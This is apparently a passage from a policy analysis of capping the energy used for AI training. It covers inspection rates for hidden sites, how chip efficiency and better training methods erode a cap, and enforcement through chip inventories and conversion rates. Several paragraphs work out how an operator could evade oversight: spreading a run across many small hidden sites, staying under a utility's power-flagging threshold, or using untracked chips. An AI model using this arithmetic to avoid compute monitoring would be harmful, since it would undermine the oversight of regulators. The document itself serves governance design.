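Training a model with 10^26 FLOP in two years takes about 130 such hidden sites. Inspectors need to visit 2.3% of the possible hosts, or about 2,700 a year, to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. A run of 10^25 FLOP needs only 13 hidden sites, so the same chance of finding one requires about 24,000 inspections a year. For comparison, the US workplace safety agency makes about 30,000 inspections a year.

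More efficient chips would help the operator in the same way as a smaller run. If each site did ten times as much computing on the same 26 kilowatts, 13 sites would be enough for 10^26 FLOP. Each site could instead use less power. By Parshall's figures, an efficient Blackwell server already provides the equivalent of 16 H100s on only about 15 kilowatts. Sacramento's utility has flagged customers who averaged more than 3.8 kilowatts. If efficiency improved by 40% a year from the H100's level, a site would fall below that threshold after nearly six years and use no more than an average household after about nine.

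### How long an energy cap lasts

An energy cap would restrict AI developers considerably for the next few years. According to Epoch AI, the power needed to train the most advanced models was doubling every year as of 2025. Chip efficiency is also rising by 40% a year, so the computation in the largest training runs grows 2.8-fold each year. If a cap froze power, that growth would fall to 1.4-fold a year. After five years, the largest run would use about 5 times as much computation as at the start, instead of 172 times.

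More efficient hardware would only slowly loosen the limit that an energy cap puts on computation. A new kind of chip takes years to design and manufacture, and adiabatic processors that could train a large model do not exist yet. Conventional chips might improve faster if a cap made efficiency more valuable, but recent gains in 16-bit efficiency have been modest.

This effect weakens over time, however. If chips' energy efficiency improves by 40% a year, a fixed energy budget allows ten times as much computing after seven years and 29 times as much after ten. On this trend, the amount allowed would keep growing for about 16 years before conventional chips reached their estimated limit, and adiabatic chips could increase it further. Efficiency could improve faster than this trend if AI systems become good at designing chips.

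Better training methods loosen the cap even faster than better chips do. Parshall uses an estimate that they currently cut the computation needed for a given result to a third each year. With a 40% annual gain in chip efficiency, one GWh can achieve 4.2 times as much each year, or ten times as much in about 19 months. Better training methods also loosen a cap on operations. McCandlish expects AI systems to take over more of the research on these methods, which could speed up progress even if training runs do not grow.

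An energy cap is therefore better suited to slowing AI development for a few years than to setting a permanent limit. A regulator who wanted a permanent limit would have to keep lowering the cap.

### Adding a chip inventory and a revised conversion rate

One remedy is to set the limit in operations and enforce it using both energy use and an inventory of chips. For each facility, the regulator would calculate two upper limits on the number of operations performed: the chips' combined peak rate multiplied by the time they run, and the metered energy multiplied by the operations per unit of energy of the most efficient chip on site. The facility cannot have performed more operations than the lower of the two.

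| Facility with 1 GWh a year | Maximum from chips, 16-bit FLOP | Maximum from energy, 16-bit FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 H100s | 3.1 × 10^25 | 5 × 10^24 |
| 1,000 Rubins | 1.2 × 10^26 | 6 to 8 × 10^24 |

The energy figure is lower in both rows. The regulator can still use the inventory to determine which efficiency to apply. The regulator can also compare the inventory with the meter reading, since a facility that draws more power than its declared chips can use may have undeclared ones.

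Without an inventory, one conversion rate has to cover every facility until the next revision, so the less often the regulator revises the rate, the lower the energy cap must be. If efficiency rises by 40% a year, annual revisions require a cap 29% lower than today's best chips would justify. Revisions every five years require a cap 81% lower, which would penalize facilities that still use older chips. An up-to-date inventory largely avoids this problem because each facility can have its own rate.

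The rate must also account for precision. A regulator who kept using the H100's 16-bit figure would assume that a GWh allows 5 × 10^24 operations, but a Rubin could perform up to 13 times as many at 4 bits with the same energy. Operations at different precisions are not all equally useful for training, so the regulator would need a separate rate for each precision.

The most serious weakness is chips missing from the inventory. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an Epoch AI count of 20.2 million advanced AI chips, 15.7 million of which Epoch traced to the companies that own them. They expect that investigators could trace many of the others but that roughly a million might remain unaccounted for. Ten thousand H100s, 1% of that million, could perform more than 10^26 FLOP in a year at 40% of their peak rate while drawing about 10 megawatts. Satellites can probably spot a facility of that size if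 nobody is trying to hide it, but the same chips could be spread over hundreds of small sites.

New chips are easier to track than old ones. TSMC makes almost all the most advanced processors, only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory they need, and only ASML makes the machines that print their finest features. A regulator with access to these companies could test each new type of chip and set its conversion rate before anyone used it. An AI system that designed a better chip would still need a factory to make it, and Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret factory for advanced chips is currently infeasible.

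Adiabatic chips would complicate the conversion rate because their efficiency depends on their speed. If the regulator knows the number of chips M and has measured a, it can calculate the highest total computing rate under a power cap P as √(PM/a). Halving either the power or the number of chips reduces this rate by only 29%, while halving both reduces it by half.

Such chips might also come from factories that the inventory does not cover, because Ice River and the circuits that Frank simulated both use older manufacturing processes. Frank's circuits are so slow that an operator would need about 1,800 times as many transistors to match an H100, and that many would be hard to conceal. If designers narrowed that gap, the regulator would have to track chips from older factories too.
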